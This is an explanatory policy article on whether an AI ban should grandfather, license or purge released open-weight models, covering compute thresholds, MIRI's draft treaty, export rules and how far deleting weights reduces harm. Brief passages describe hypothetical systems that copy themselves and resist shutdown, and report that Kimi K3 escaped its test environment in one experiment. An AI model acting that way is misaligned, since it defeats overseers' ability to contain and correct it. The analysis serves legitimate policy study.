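# Grandfathering existing open-weight models under an AI ban: thresholds, registries, licences and expiry dates

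## What must an AI ban decide about models already released?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run, copy and modify it. An AI ban is a legal prohibition, national or international, on developing general AI beyond a stated limit. So far such bans exist only as proposals. A government that adopted one would stop new training runs above the limit, but it would also have to decide whether companies, universities and individuals could keep using the models they already had. Exempting existing things from some or all of a new rule is called grandfathering.

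### Weights, training and use

A model such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and anyone who downloads them has the model. SiliconANGLE, in *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), compares them to dials whose settings shape the model's output. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's main GPT models are closed, so customers send requests to a server and never receive the weights. "Open source" is a stricter term than "open-weight", and Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves it for releases that also include the training data and code, such as OLMo from the research institute Ai2, which outsiders could in principle retrain from scratch.

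Training sets the dials. The model guesses the next piece of a text, a program measures the error and adjusts the parameters to reduce it, and this goes on over trillions of pieces, which engineers call tokens. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The standard estimate, which *UberWeb* (2026) applies to a list of open models, is:

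training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six in the estimate counts roughly two operations per parameter per token to predict the next token, and four more to work out the correction. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has a trillion parameters, but only 32 billion are active on any one token, and the estimate counts only those. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025), so the estimate is 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Qwen3-8B, which is small enough to run on a good laptop, comes to 1.7 × 10^24, more than half as much, because Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

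Post-training is any further training that changes the parameters after this main run. Anysphere built Composer 2, a model for its coding tool Cursor, on a version of Kimi, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Composer 2 is therefore a derivative, meaning a model made from another by fine-tuning, merging, compressing or otherwise altering its parameters. Making a derivative can take substantial compute. *Thomson* (2026), the developers' paper on Thomson-1.0-Large, puts their further training of an existing model at about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, some 15% of the figure for Kimi K2.

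Inference means running a trained model to get outputs. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the example of farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis on the phone, with no signal. No outside company sees the request. This privacy is part of the appeal of open weights, but it would also make such use hard for a regulator to observe.

Scaffolding is the software around a model, such as tools, memory and control loops, that increases what the model can do without changing its parameters. Airbnb's customer-service agent, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen. Any software Airbnb has written to pass guests' questions to the model and act on its answers is scaffolding. An inspector who compared the model's weights with Alibaba's original would not detect it.

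### Why some people want a ban

Supporters of an AI ban think developers will build systems far more capable than people before anyone has solved alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, sets out their worry: nobody at present knows how to align AI, the research could take years, and a superintelligent system with hostile aims would hide them until it was ready to act, so governments could not count on a smaller disaster to warn them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has drafted an international agreement on the subject, concludes that development has to stop first. The blog's author is neutral on open weights. He says that most AI safety organisations are too, and that the few whose policies would rule them out regard this as collateral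 damage. If that is right, people drafting a ban have some freedom in deciding how to treat existing models, since their target is systems that nobody has built yet.

### Four ways to treat the existing stock

A government that bans AI has four basic choices for models already released. The table shows how each would apply to Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model as of December 2026, and to the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

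| Choice | Running Kimi K3.1 Pro unaltered | Running Qwen3-8B unaltered | Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave released models alone | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Leave them, but limit modification | Lawful | Lawful | Unlawful beyond the limit |
| Keep only those below a line (here, one between the two models) | Unlawful | Lawful | Depends on the rule for derivatives |
| Withdraw them all | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |

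Exempting models already released is the easiest policy to administer, because the law needs only a cut-off date for release and nobody has to inspect anything. The White House took a similar approach in the summer of 2026 in a much milder setting, a voluntary scheme for reviewing closed models before release. Its framework states that nothing in it restricts open models once they are out, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A reasonable argument for the exemption is that it concedes little, since someone who downloads a model can use it but does not become a frontier laboratory, as Astral Codex Ten points out. The same post also raises the objection that anybody can take a model trained to refuse to hack and retrain it to hack.

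A limit on modification would answer that objection. People could keep running the models they have, but further training would be unlawful, or lawful only up to some amount. The limit would be hard to enforce. Even Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from companies defending open weights, acknowledges that modified versions "are difficult to trace or reverse".

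A ban that divides existing models by a threshold would let people keep the cassava model but not the strongest ones. The threshold could be based on training compute or the results of capability tests. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* argues for something close to the second option, under which any model, including Chinese open-weight ones, would have to pass tests for cybersecurity, bioweapons and loss of human control to stay on the market. A threshold needs more administration than a cut-off date. It may require a registry of permitted models (an official list of those that people may lawfully hold or run) and licensed retention, which lets named holders keep a model that everyone else must give up. Lawmakers may also want a sunset clause, which ends an exemption on a set date unless they renew it.

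Withdrawing everything means a purge, a legal duty to stop hosting, using and holding the models and to delete all copies. The government would not have to sort models, but small models that run on phones would be banned along with Kimi. Anthropic, which does not advocate unrestricted release, holds that weights cannot be withdrawn once they are out. Whether a purge does any good if some copies survive is a separate question.

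### What is already public

Published counts of open-weight models by training compute lag well behind releases. *Almost half of large-scale models have published, downloadable weights* (Cottier, You and Martemianova, 2024) lists 84 large models with known compute and downloadable weights, most of them between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. A year later, their research group, Epoch AI, listed 33 open and closed models at or above 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it could not rule out. The list included Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, above the estimate for the original GPT-4. For mid-2025, MIRI counted 50 to 100 open and closed models above 10^24 FLOP, a level exceeded even by Qwen3-8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop.

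All these figures are too low for a regulator to rely on now. Epoch counted Llama 3.1 405B once, regardless of how many fine-tuned versions other people had made. More models have also been released since. Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models has five entries from August 2025 to August 2026: OpenAI's gpt-oss, three versions of GLM from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), and Kimi K3, which at 2.8 trillion parameters was the largest open model when Moonshot AI announced it in *Kimi K3* (2026).

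*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures in days how far open models trail closed ones. It compares each open model with the first publicly available closed model to match its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, was 93 days behind Claude Fable 5.1. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Kimi's lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day with each day that passed. So an exemption with a cut-off date of 3 December would have covered a model about as good as the best that anyone could buy at the start of September.

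Other measurements put the open models further back. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on its index. For hacking skills alone, Barry found a lag of six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). An older LessWrong analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. A likely reason is that developers can tune a model, knowingly or not, to public questions. If so, indexes built from public tests somewhat overstate the abilities of open models. Raschka also cautions that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

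Open-weight models that lag the frontier by half a year still give the public considerable capability. *Open-weight models*, an overview of Epoch AI's work, reports that the group's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working one-click attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. The overview also includes an August 2025 finding that models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

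People also use these models heavily. In Mozilla's 2026 survey of developers, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many models, eight of the ten busiest models in August 2026 were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of AI users, and large firms often buy directly from a laboratory. Still, a purge would interrupt working products at many companies.

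### The American dispute of July 2026

No government has yet had to choose among the four courses under an AI ban. The closest case is an argument in Washington over whether American companies should be allowed to use Chinese open-weight models.

The Trump administration had been privately debating restrictions on Chinese AI for a year. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, a trade blacklist that would have cut off American access without a licence. The White House considered letting companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials wary of regulation blocked both plans, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). In June 2026 an interagency panel approved blacklisting DeepSeek and more than a hundred other Chinese firms, but the administration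 held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026).

Then, on 16 July, Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which was close to the best American models and much cheaper. The options now included sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the makers of such models, according to a New York Times report summarised by The Decoder. In public, officials complained mainly about distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. They accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable this way but defended open models in general. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) read that distinction as groundwork for action against particular Chinese firms.

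Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the industry's reply, an open letter of 24 July that some 270 companies and organisations eventually signed. The signatories argue that open weights widen access, maintain competition and free customers from dependence on a single supplier. They acknowledge that developers cannot control weights after release, but respond that attackers will have advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of comparable strength, and that outside researchers can find and repair flaws in a model they can examine. Google and OpenAI held back at first but signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic did not sign, and critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused it of using safety to protect its business.

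Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered on 27 July that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". In Anthropic's statement, he calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argues that banning their use by American businesses would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological weapons, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to plan such attacks. He concedes that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but denies that this was ever his aim. He wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models before release, both open and closed, with less capable ones exempt. He also disputes the letter's claim about defenders, arguing that in biology an attacker might need only a model and widely available materials, while a defence takes years to build.

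Amodei's wording allows a good deal of restriction. Astral Codex Ten called the statement ambiguous because the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and Amodei does not say what should happen to them then. Testing before release also comes too late for Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot had promised to release the day he published. Anthropic, the company most worried about open weights, therefore offered no rule for models already in circulation, and the letter's signatories did not want one.

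The administration backed away from a ban after the outcry. By November, AsiaOne reported, it had imposed no restrictions on the models and was considering the milder step of requiring American companies to disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. Even the harshest options reported in the press worked through trade, hosting and procurement, and none would have required anyone to delete a copy.

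## How do proposed bans and existing rules treat earlier models?

MIRI's proposals for an AI ban would let people keep running existing models. So would the two American measures closest to the subject, an export rule from January 2025 and a testing framework from August 2026. The reasons vary, and include that nobody could enforce a withdrawal and that present models are not dangerous enough to need one. Only the first of these would still apply once somebody released a dangerous model. None of these texts works out a purge by threshold, in which people would have to delete larger models but could keep smaller ones.

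### MIRI's three limits

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP and post-training with more than 10^23 FLOP. Any training or post-training run above 10^22 FLOP would need prior approval.

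Older models come in through the definition of post-training, which covers any training performed on an AI created before the agreement takes effect. Without that provision, a company could carry on training Kimi K2 for months, describe the work as a new training run and claim the higher limit. With it, the rules are these:

| Compute used in the run | Training a new model | Further training of an older model |
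|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | Approval needed | Approval needed |
| 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval needed | Banned |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | Banned |

To get approval, the developer would have to report all its training code and data and estimate the run's FLOP. Inspectors from both the United States and China would attend in person, and both would have to agree in writing. The run could use only techniques on an official whitelist. The Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's expert staff, could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also grant exceptions for activities such as medical technology and safety testing, unless either country vetoed them.

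Nobody would need permission for computation below 10^22 FLOP. Sixteen Nvidia H100s, which are standard data-centre chips, need about a week to do that much. Sixteen cost around $500,000 in 2025, so a hobbyist would not exceed the threshold by accident. MIRI's *Summary* compares sixteen H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

The agreement's limits restrict making models much more than using them. Nobody could again train a model like Qwen3-8B (1.7 × 10^24 FLOP), DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP), but anyone who had a copy of one could run it. Making Thomson-1.0-Large, which used 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP of further training, would be unlawful after the agreement took effect.

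### Why the draft leaves use alone

In their notes on the training article, Scher and colleagues explain that developers have already published the weights of many models above 10^24 FLOP, and "it is not feasible to prevent people from using them". They think it is feasible to prevent large modifications. Heavy post-training usually takes many chips working together, which inspectors may be able to find, whereas running a finished model takes only a few.

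They also write that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to advance the creation of superintelligence much through inference. They see legitimate reasons to keep running services such as the existing versions of ChatGPT, and they expect it to be much easier to check that nobody is creating a new AI than to check that an old one is doing nothing dangerous.

The agreement would still affect where people run large models. Within 120 days, every group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s would have to be in a declared facility, where inspectors would check that nobody was using the chips for banned training. Owners would keep their chips and could use them for inference. A company serving Kimi to thousands of customers would therefore be inspected, while a person with a smaller cluster would not. If officials decided they could no longer verify how a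 facility was using its chips, the operator would have to switch them off, even if they were only running older models.

These hardware rules enforce the limit on new training better than the limit on older models. By MIRI's figures, sixteen H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which makes a secret run of that size impractical, but they would reach 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks.

The limits largely don't cover scaffolding. The agreement defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, so someone who gives an old model better tools or prompts uses up none of the allowance. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better inference algorithms, and they want the Technical Body to watch for new prompting methods that make an old AI much better at some critical task. But the article on testing lets officials require evaluations only of models that came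 from declared training within the limits, which excludes any model that predates the agreement and that nobody has trained further.

The draft also defines an older model by when a developer created it and sets no cut-off date for release. A company could therefore train a model before the agreement took effect, keep it private for a year and then publish the weights. The only obstacle would be the first article's general duty not to permit activities that materially advance towards superintelligence, and the company could dispute whether publication did that. Lawmakers who want to exempt only models that are already public would need to add a cut-off date for release.

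Scher and colleagues would have preferred limits based on what a model can do, but they chose compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. That is a good reason to use compute for new models, but it doesn't apply to released ones, which anyone can test. MIRI's choice of compute for future training therefore leaves open how a government should classify existing models.

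### Who could change the numbers

Scher and colleagues call the thresholds guesses that need further study. Under Article III, the Director-General, who heads the Technical Body, could change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and decide by consensus. The Technical Body could also propose less urgent changes, which either country could veto.

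*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same three limits but a different council. Its fifteen members would be the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council and ten elected members. If they could not reach consensus on a change within 24 hours, a majority of those voting would decide. This version is also easier on developers, who would report a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance and could go ahead if the agency neither replied nor asked for more time within thirty days.

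The size of the council would matter to people who hold older models if somebody wanted to tighten the rules. On a council of two, either China or the United States could keep the post-training limit at 10^23 FLOP indefinitely by refusing to agree to a lower one, but neither could do so alone on a council of fifteen.

In both versions, the emergency power covers the FLOP thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research. None of these lets officials withdraw a model directly. A lower training limit does not affect models that have already been trained. A lower cluster limit would affect them indirectly, because fewer people could run the largest models outside an inspected facility. Scher and colleagues mention eight H100s as a possible revised limit. Banning the use of older models outright would presumably require an amendment, which in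 the two-member version needs both countries' consent.

### Barnett's condition

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) justifies the exemption differently. Barnett would permit inference on existing systems because they "are not catastrophically dangerous". He also worked on the MIRI draft, and here he asks which developments would leave governments unable to restrain AI, treating the draft's regime as the one to preserve.

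He defines a catastrophically dangerous model broadly, as one that can cause catastrophic harm directly, that can substantially help someone develop a model that could, or that someone could modify to do either. The last condition matters most for open weights, because a model that is harmless as published can still meet the definition because of what others could turn it into.

If such a model appeared, Barnett would require governments to monitor inference, either by detecting prohibited work, such as the development of biological weapons or AI research, or by verifying that chips run only approved models. The second method would amount to a registry of permitted models that governments enforce through the hardware. Both methods would require finding and monitoring much smaller clusters than those used for training, because a developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier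 model but only a handful to run it. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte. The largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, sixteen H100s, has 1.28 terabytes of memory, just enough to hold them.

Barnett thinks that containment on these terms may be prohibitively difficult, and that it would be far easier never to train the dangerous model. He does not propose deleting the weights as a remedy, and he calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem even for a model that has never left its developer. He thinks the release of a catastrophically dangerous model would be almost impossible to reverse. If a developer had shared the weights with only a few people, he thinks the authorities might be able to stop further spread, but would struggle to confirm that they had.

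He also has a political reason for leaving existing models alone. As people and businesses come to depend on AI, they see more clearly what they would lose through restraint, and they would be less likely to oppose rules that let them keep what they have. This argument does not depend on how dangerous the models are, though it would be hard to maintain after a disaster.

The weak point in Barnett's argument is its factual premise. He runs no tests on existing models, and he concedes that nobody knows how to measure whether a given system could set off dangerous AI development without human help. The premise also goes out of date quickly. He published in August 2026, and Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. The Firefox attacks that Epoch AI's researchers built with GLM-5.3 were well short of a catastrophe, but hacking is one of the abilities that could eventually decide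 whether the exemption holds. Someone would have to reassess the premise for each strong release, and Barnett does not name a body to do it.

If someone did publish a catastrophically dangerous model, Barnett's main reason for exempting it would no longer apply, but MIRI's practical reason, that nobody can stop people from using released weights, would still hold. The government would then want to withdraw the model but have no proven way to do so.

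### The missing purge

A law that required the removal of existing models above a threshold would need to define the threshold, set a deadline, assign duties to people who host or hold copies, and include a rule for derivatives. Neither MIRI's draft nor Barnett's paper supplies these provisions. No article of the draft covers hosting, copying or holding weights. Its list of steps governments could take now includes working with China on standards for open-weight models and biological or similar weapons, but it does not describe the standards. By contrast, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, promised early on to exempt existing open-source models.

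MIRI's proposed agreement comes closest to a purge in its article on withdrawal. A country that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, help the others certify that it could no longer train, post-train or deploy dangerous systems, including any above the agreement's thresholds. Read literally, that covers existing models such as DeepSeek-R1 and even Qwen3-8B. On that reading, a country that left could not use models above 10^24 FLOP, though members still could. The country would give up or disable its large chip clusters, but nobody would delete any weights, and its citizens could still run Qwen3-8B on their laptops.

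To show that a treaty can set a limit below the highest level already reached, Scher and colleagues cite historical precedents that go further than their own draft. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the displacement of warships and listed by name the ships that the United States and other naval powers had to scrap. The START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than four thousand warheads each. The equivalent for AI would be to purge existing models above a threshold. MIRI's draft adopts a limit but doesn't require such a purge, probably because models, unlike ships, are hard for inspectors to count and can survive as copies.

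### The export rule of January 2025

The United States has written one binding rule that had to address published weights, although it concerned exports and did not ban anything at home. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, issued a rule that would require a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad. The new classification, ECCN 4E091, covered models trained with 10^26 or more operations. National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) describes these as the first American export controls on AI models. BIS would normally approve exports to listed allied countries and refuse them elsewhere.

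BIS exempted open-weight models from its export controls. It said this followed its general practice, as American export regulations do not apply to software and technology that are already published. The agency wanted to control closed weights because a thief could copy them and send them anywhere in the world instantly. Foreign users can download published weights without stealing them or needing an exporter's help.

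The rule exempted published weights regardless of a model's age, so this was not strictly grandfathering. A model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have been exempt even if its developer had published it a month after the rule appeared. A ban with the same wording would leave a large gap, since anyone who managed to train a forbidden model could make its weights lawful by publishing them.

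The limit also moved with the best open model. As National Law Review describes it, the rule did not cover a closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published one. If M is the number of operations used to train that published model, a closed model would have needed a licence only if its own training operations came to at least:

the larger of 10^26 and M

A separate test applied to derivatives. A model built on open weights kept the exemption unless its developer had added more training operations than:

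the larger of 2.5 × 10^25 and 0.25 × M

The allowance for derivatives was thus always a quarter of the main limit. In January 2025 the fixed figures probably applied. If Llama 3.1 405B counted as the most advanced published model, M was 3.8 × 10^25, well below 10^26. A company could have added 2.5 × 10^25 operations to Llama 3.1 405B, about two-thirds of its original training compute, and exported the result without a licence. MIRI's allowance for further training of an older model is 250 times smaller. The allowances differ because BIS was trying to keep the most advanced closed models out of certain countries, while MIRI wants general AI to stop improving.

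A moving limit makes sense for exports, because locking up a model that is weaker than one anybody can download adds little security, and requiring a licence would hamper the company's business. Under an AI ban, a moving limit would give developers a reason to publish the largest model they could before the cut-off date, because doing so would raise the limit for everyone. After that date, if the ban worked, M would stay the same. Barnett expects governments to have to lower their training limit as developers learn to get more from the same compute.

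Someone also has to determine M. Companies could classify their own models using BIS guidance or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS to decide. A government that used the best released model as its yardstick under a ban would need the same procedures, but developers do not always disclose how much compute they used.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, the month companies were due to start complying with its licence requirements, so it was never properly tested.

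### The White House framework of August 2026

The Trump administration's framework for testing AI would also exempt open-weight models, according to three people familiar with the policy cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). They said it would focus on the best products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The framework follows an executive order of 2 June 2026 and asks developers to let the government examine advanced models for cybersecurity risks before release.

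*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption slightly differently, as covering open-weight models made by American companies. The difference may not matter much, since a scheme that requests models from American developers would not cover Moonshot or Alibaba anyway. Outsiders cannot check the wording because, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about* (2026), the White House did not release the framework after finalising it in August.

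According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), only closed American models with "state-of-the-art" hacking abilities on benchmarks would go to the government for testing, and developers and officials might disagree about which models those are. Open-weight models that are not reviewed at first might have to undergo review later if their capabilities increase sharply.

If that is right, the exemption depends on capability, as Barnett's does. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models do not yet match the best American ones, but on Raschka's measure the strongest open model was only three months behind in early December. A review could work for the next open-weight model if the developer submitted it before publishing. It would come too late for a model already in circulation, and officials could do little more than test that model and warn the people who defend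 computer networks.

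## What does removing a released model achieve if copies survive?

The main objection to a purge is that withdrawing a harmless model gains little and takes away something its users value, while withdrawing a model that could cause a catastrophe with a single copy is not enough, because somebody will keep one. The objection is strong in these two cases but much weaker for a model that does serious harm only when many people use it, because a law can then do some good without reaching everyone.

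### Why nobody can confirm that every copy is gone

Governments can withdraw a closed model quickly. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Customers had never held the weights, so they could not keep running the models themselves.

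A downloaded copy of a top open-weight model is about one terabyte, by Barnett's figure, and fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Kimi K3, the largest, takes up about 1.4 terabytes, because Moonshot AI stores most of its 2.8 trillion parameters at four bits (half a byte) each. That is slightly more than the combined memory of the sixteen H100s that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored, so the draft's hardware rules might just reach Kimi K3, but not most other open models.

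Running a model also takes far less hardware than training it. According to the chip-rental company Vast.ai, one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips can run Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Barnett puts the number of chips needed to train a frontier model at 10,000 to 100,000, which is 1,250 to 12,500 times as many. Inspectors would have to look for single servers to find everyone running a finished model.

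Barnett explains that deletion is hard to verify even in the easiest case, a model that its developer has trained but never released. Ordinary training spreads copies of the weights over many chips and saves intermediate versions. Even a tamper-proof log of the whole process would not prove that every copy had been deleted, since somebody might have extracted the weights from the hardware, and the developer could do this more easily than an outsider. A government that honestly deleted everything could not prove it to a rival, because no search can show that no copies are left.

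Publication makes this much worse, because the copies are no longer in one company's buildings. According to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, a developer that publishes weights permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users, improve safeguards and withdraw the model. For models with dangerous capabilities, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the result as a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

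### What a law can still reach

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks people exaggerate the problem of surviving copies. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that mandatory safety reviews have no force unless governments ban the models that fail, including open-weight ones. Against the common claim that such a ban would stop only legitimate users, MacCarthy argues that people generally get weights from a model-sharing platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that American law can reach all of these companies. Ordinary firms would find a banned model as unattractive as anything else on the dark web. He adds that governments ban guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material even though some people break those laws.

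MacCarthy's argument works better for a model that fails its review before release than for one already in circulation, because anyone who downloaded the weights last year no longer needs Hugging Face. The comparison with guns is also imperfect, since seizing a gun leaves one fewer in the world, while any remaining copy of a model can replace deleted ones. Copyright is a closer comparison. A film is as easy to copy as a set of weights, but each illegal copy does only a little damage, so a law that prevents most copying is worth having. The value of a purge depends on whether a model's harm also builds up a little with each copy.

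MacCarthy thinks the real gap in enforcement is that some facilities, companies and customers are outside American jurisdiction. He proposes closing it by cooperating with China, and notes that the two countries' police already work together against online scam centres. If both countries joined a ban, some of that cooperation would already be in place.

The closest thing to a test of his argument involves much smaller models. Civitai is a site for sharing models that generate images, and *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found that its policy did not explicitly prohibit models of identifiable people made without their consent. In 2025 Civitai banned models designed to produce the likeness of real people, citing new laws and pressure from payment processors. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* called the site a critical resource for people making non-consensual sexual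 images. The Oxford Internet Institute, whose researchers had analysed 35,000 models of real people, said all of them would be removed from the platform.

*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) reports that about 5,000 of the banned models then turned up on Hugging Face, although Hugging Face's rules also prohibited them. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that some stayed accessible even after further removals. If the two counts are comparable, about a seventh of the models remained publicly available. Removal did not eliminate the models, but it looks like a partial success if the aim was to make them harder for casual users to find, though a count of models does not show how many fewer images people made.

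### Three bands of danger

Dividing models by how their harm depends on the number of users shows where the dilemma holds.

| Band | Example | What a purge achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | A model that diagnoses cassava disease on a phone | Almost nothing, and people lose a useful tool |
| Dangerous only when widely used | A model that thousands of people use to make abusive images | Reduces the harm as use falls |
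| Dangerous from a single copy | A system that can spread by itself and resist shutdown | May lower the risk, but cannot contain it |

A single surviving copy would be most clearly dangerous if it could spread by itself. Barnett writes that future systems may be able to acquire computing power, copy themselves to new servers and adapt when people try to shut them down. Some might spread widely without doing much damage. For a dangerous one, he cites a RAND study of extreme countermeasures, such as shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, and warns that even these might fail. It would hardly matter how many people obeyed an order to delete the model, because the system would no longer need users.

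Models in the middle band, which are dangerous only when widely used, can cause harm through accidents as well as deliberate abuse, including when companies use AI agents for ordinary work. MacCarthy reports that Kimi K3 escaped its test environment during one experiment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems. If agents misbehave once in many thousands of tasks, the number of accidents depends on how many tasks people give them. A purge should work well against these accidents because the companies running the most agents are also the most likely to obey.

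Scale also matters to supporters of an AI ban because existing models might speed up the research they want to stop. One copy on one server can do only a limited amount of research. A laboratory that wanted thousands of copies working day and night would need thousands of chips, which inspectors are much more likely to find. Barnett makes a similar point about models that become more capable when run for longer: if running them long enough to be dangerous takes a great deal of compute, it may be possible only on large clusters that governments already monitor.

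A single model can be in different bands for different harms. A strong model might be harmless in biology but still help thousands of amateurs break into poorly defended computers. The evidence on open-weight models is best for hacking. In July 2026 AISI published tests of GLM-5.2, then the most capable open-weight model for hacking, on a simulated corporate network. A complete attack had 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average GLM-5.2 stalled at around step 11, even though nobody was defending the network. A run cost an estimated $46, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5.

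AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Kimi K3 together. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the most recent frontier models. These results and the Firefox attacks that Epoch AI's researchers built with GLM-5.3 suggest that the best open models of mid-2026 were in the middle band for hacking. These models made attacks cheaper and easier, but nothing in the tests suggests that one person with one copy could cause a catastrophe. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a regulator would need newer tests.

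### How much harm a purge removes

Suppose that 1,000 people misuse a model, and that a purge stops 950 of them, or 95%. The 50 most determined continue. If each determined user does *k* times as much harm as each of the others, the share of the original harm that remains is:

50*k* / (50*k* + 950)

| Harm per determined user, compared with a casual one (*k*) | Harm that remains | Fall in harm |
|---|---|---|
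| The same | 5% | 95% |
| 10 times | 34% | 66% |
| 19 times | 50% | 50% |
| 100 times | 84% | 16% |

So stopping 95% of the people who misuse a model could remove nearly all of the harm or less than a fifth of it. Abusive images are probably near the top of the table, because many people make them and no small group does most of the damage. Organised hacking is probably further down. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes Scattered Spider, a loose community of young hackers whom the US Justice Department links to more than 100 intrusions and over $100 million in ransom payments. Security firms concluded that two to four people drove most of its activity, choosing the targets and recruiting a team for each attack. A purge probably wouldn't deter organisers like these, though it might deprive them of some less committed recruits.

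The 95% is an assumption, and it may be too high. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools their organisations had prohibited. A law with penalties should get better compliance than an office policy. Gomes also worries, more broadly, that restriction moves people from settings that can be audited to unsupervised ones. He expects this to happen much less where people have a monitored alternative, such as subsidised access to models in the cloud. People would therefore probably comply better with a purge that left hosted models running than with one that removed those too.

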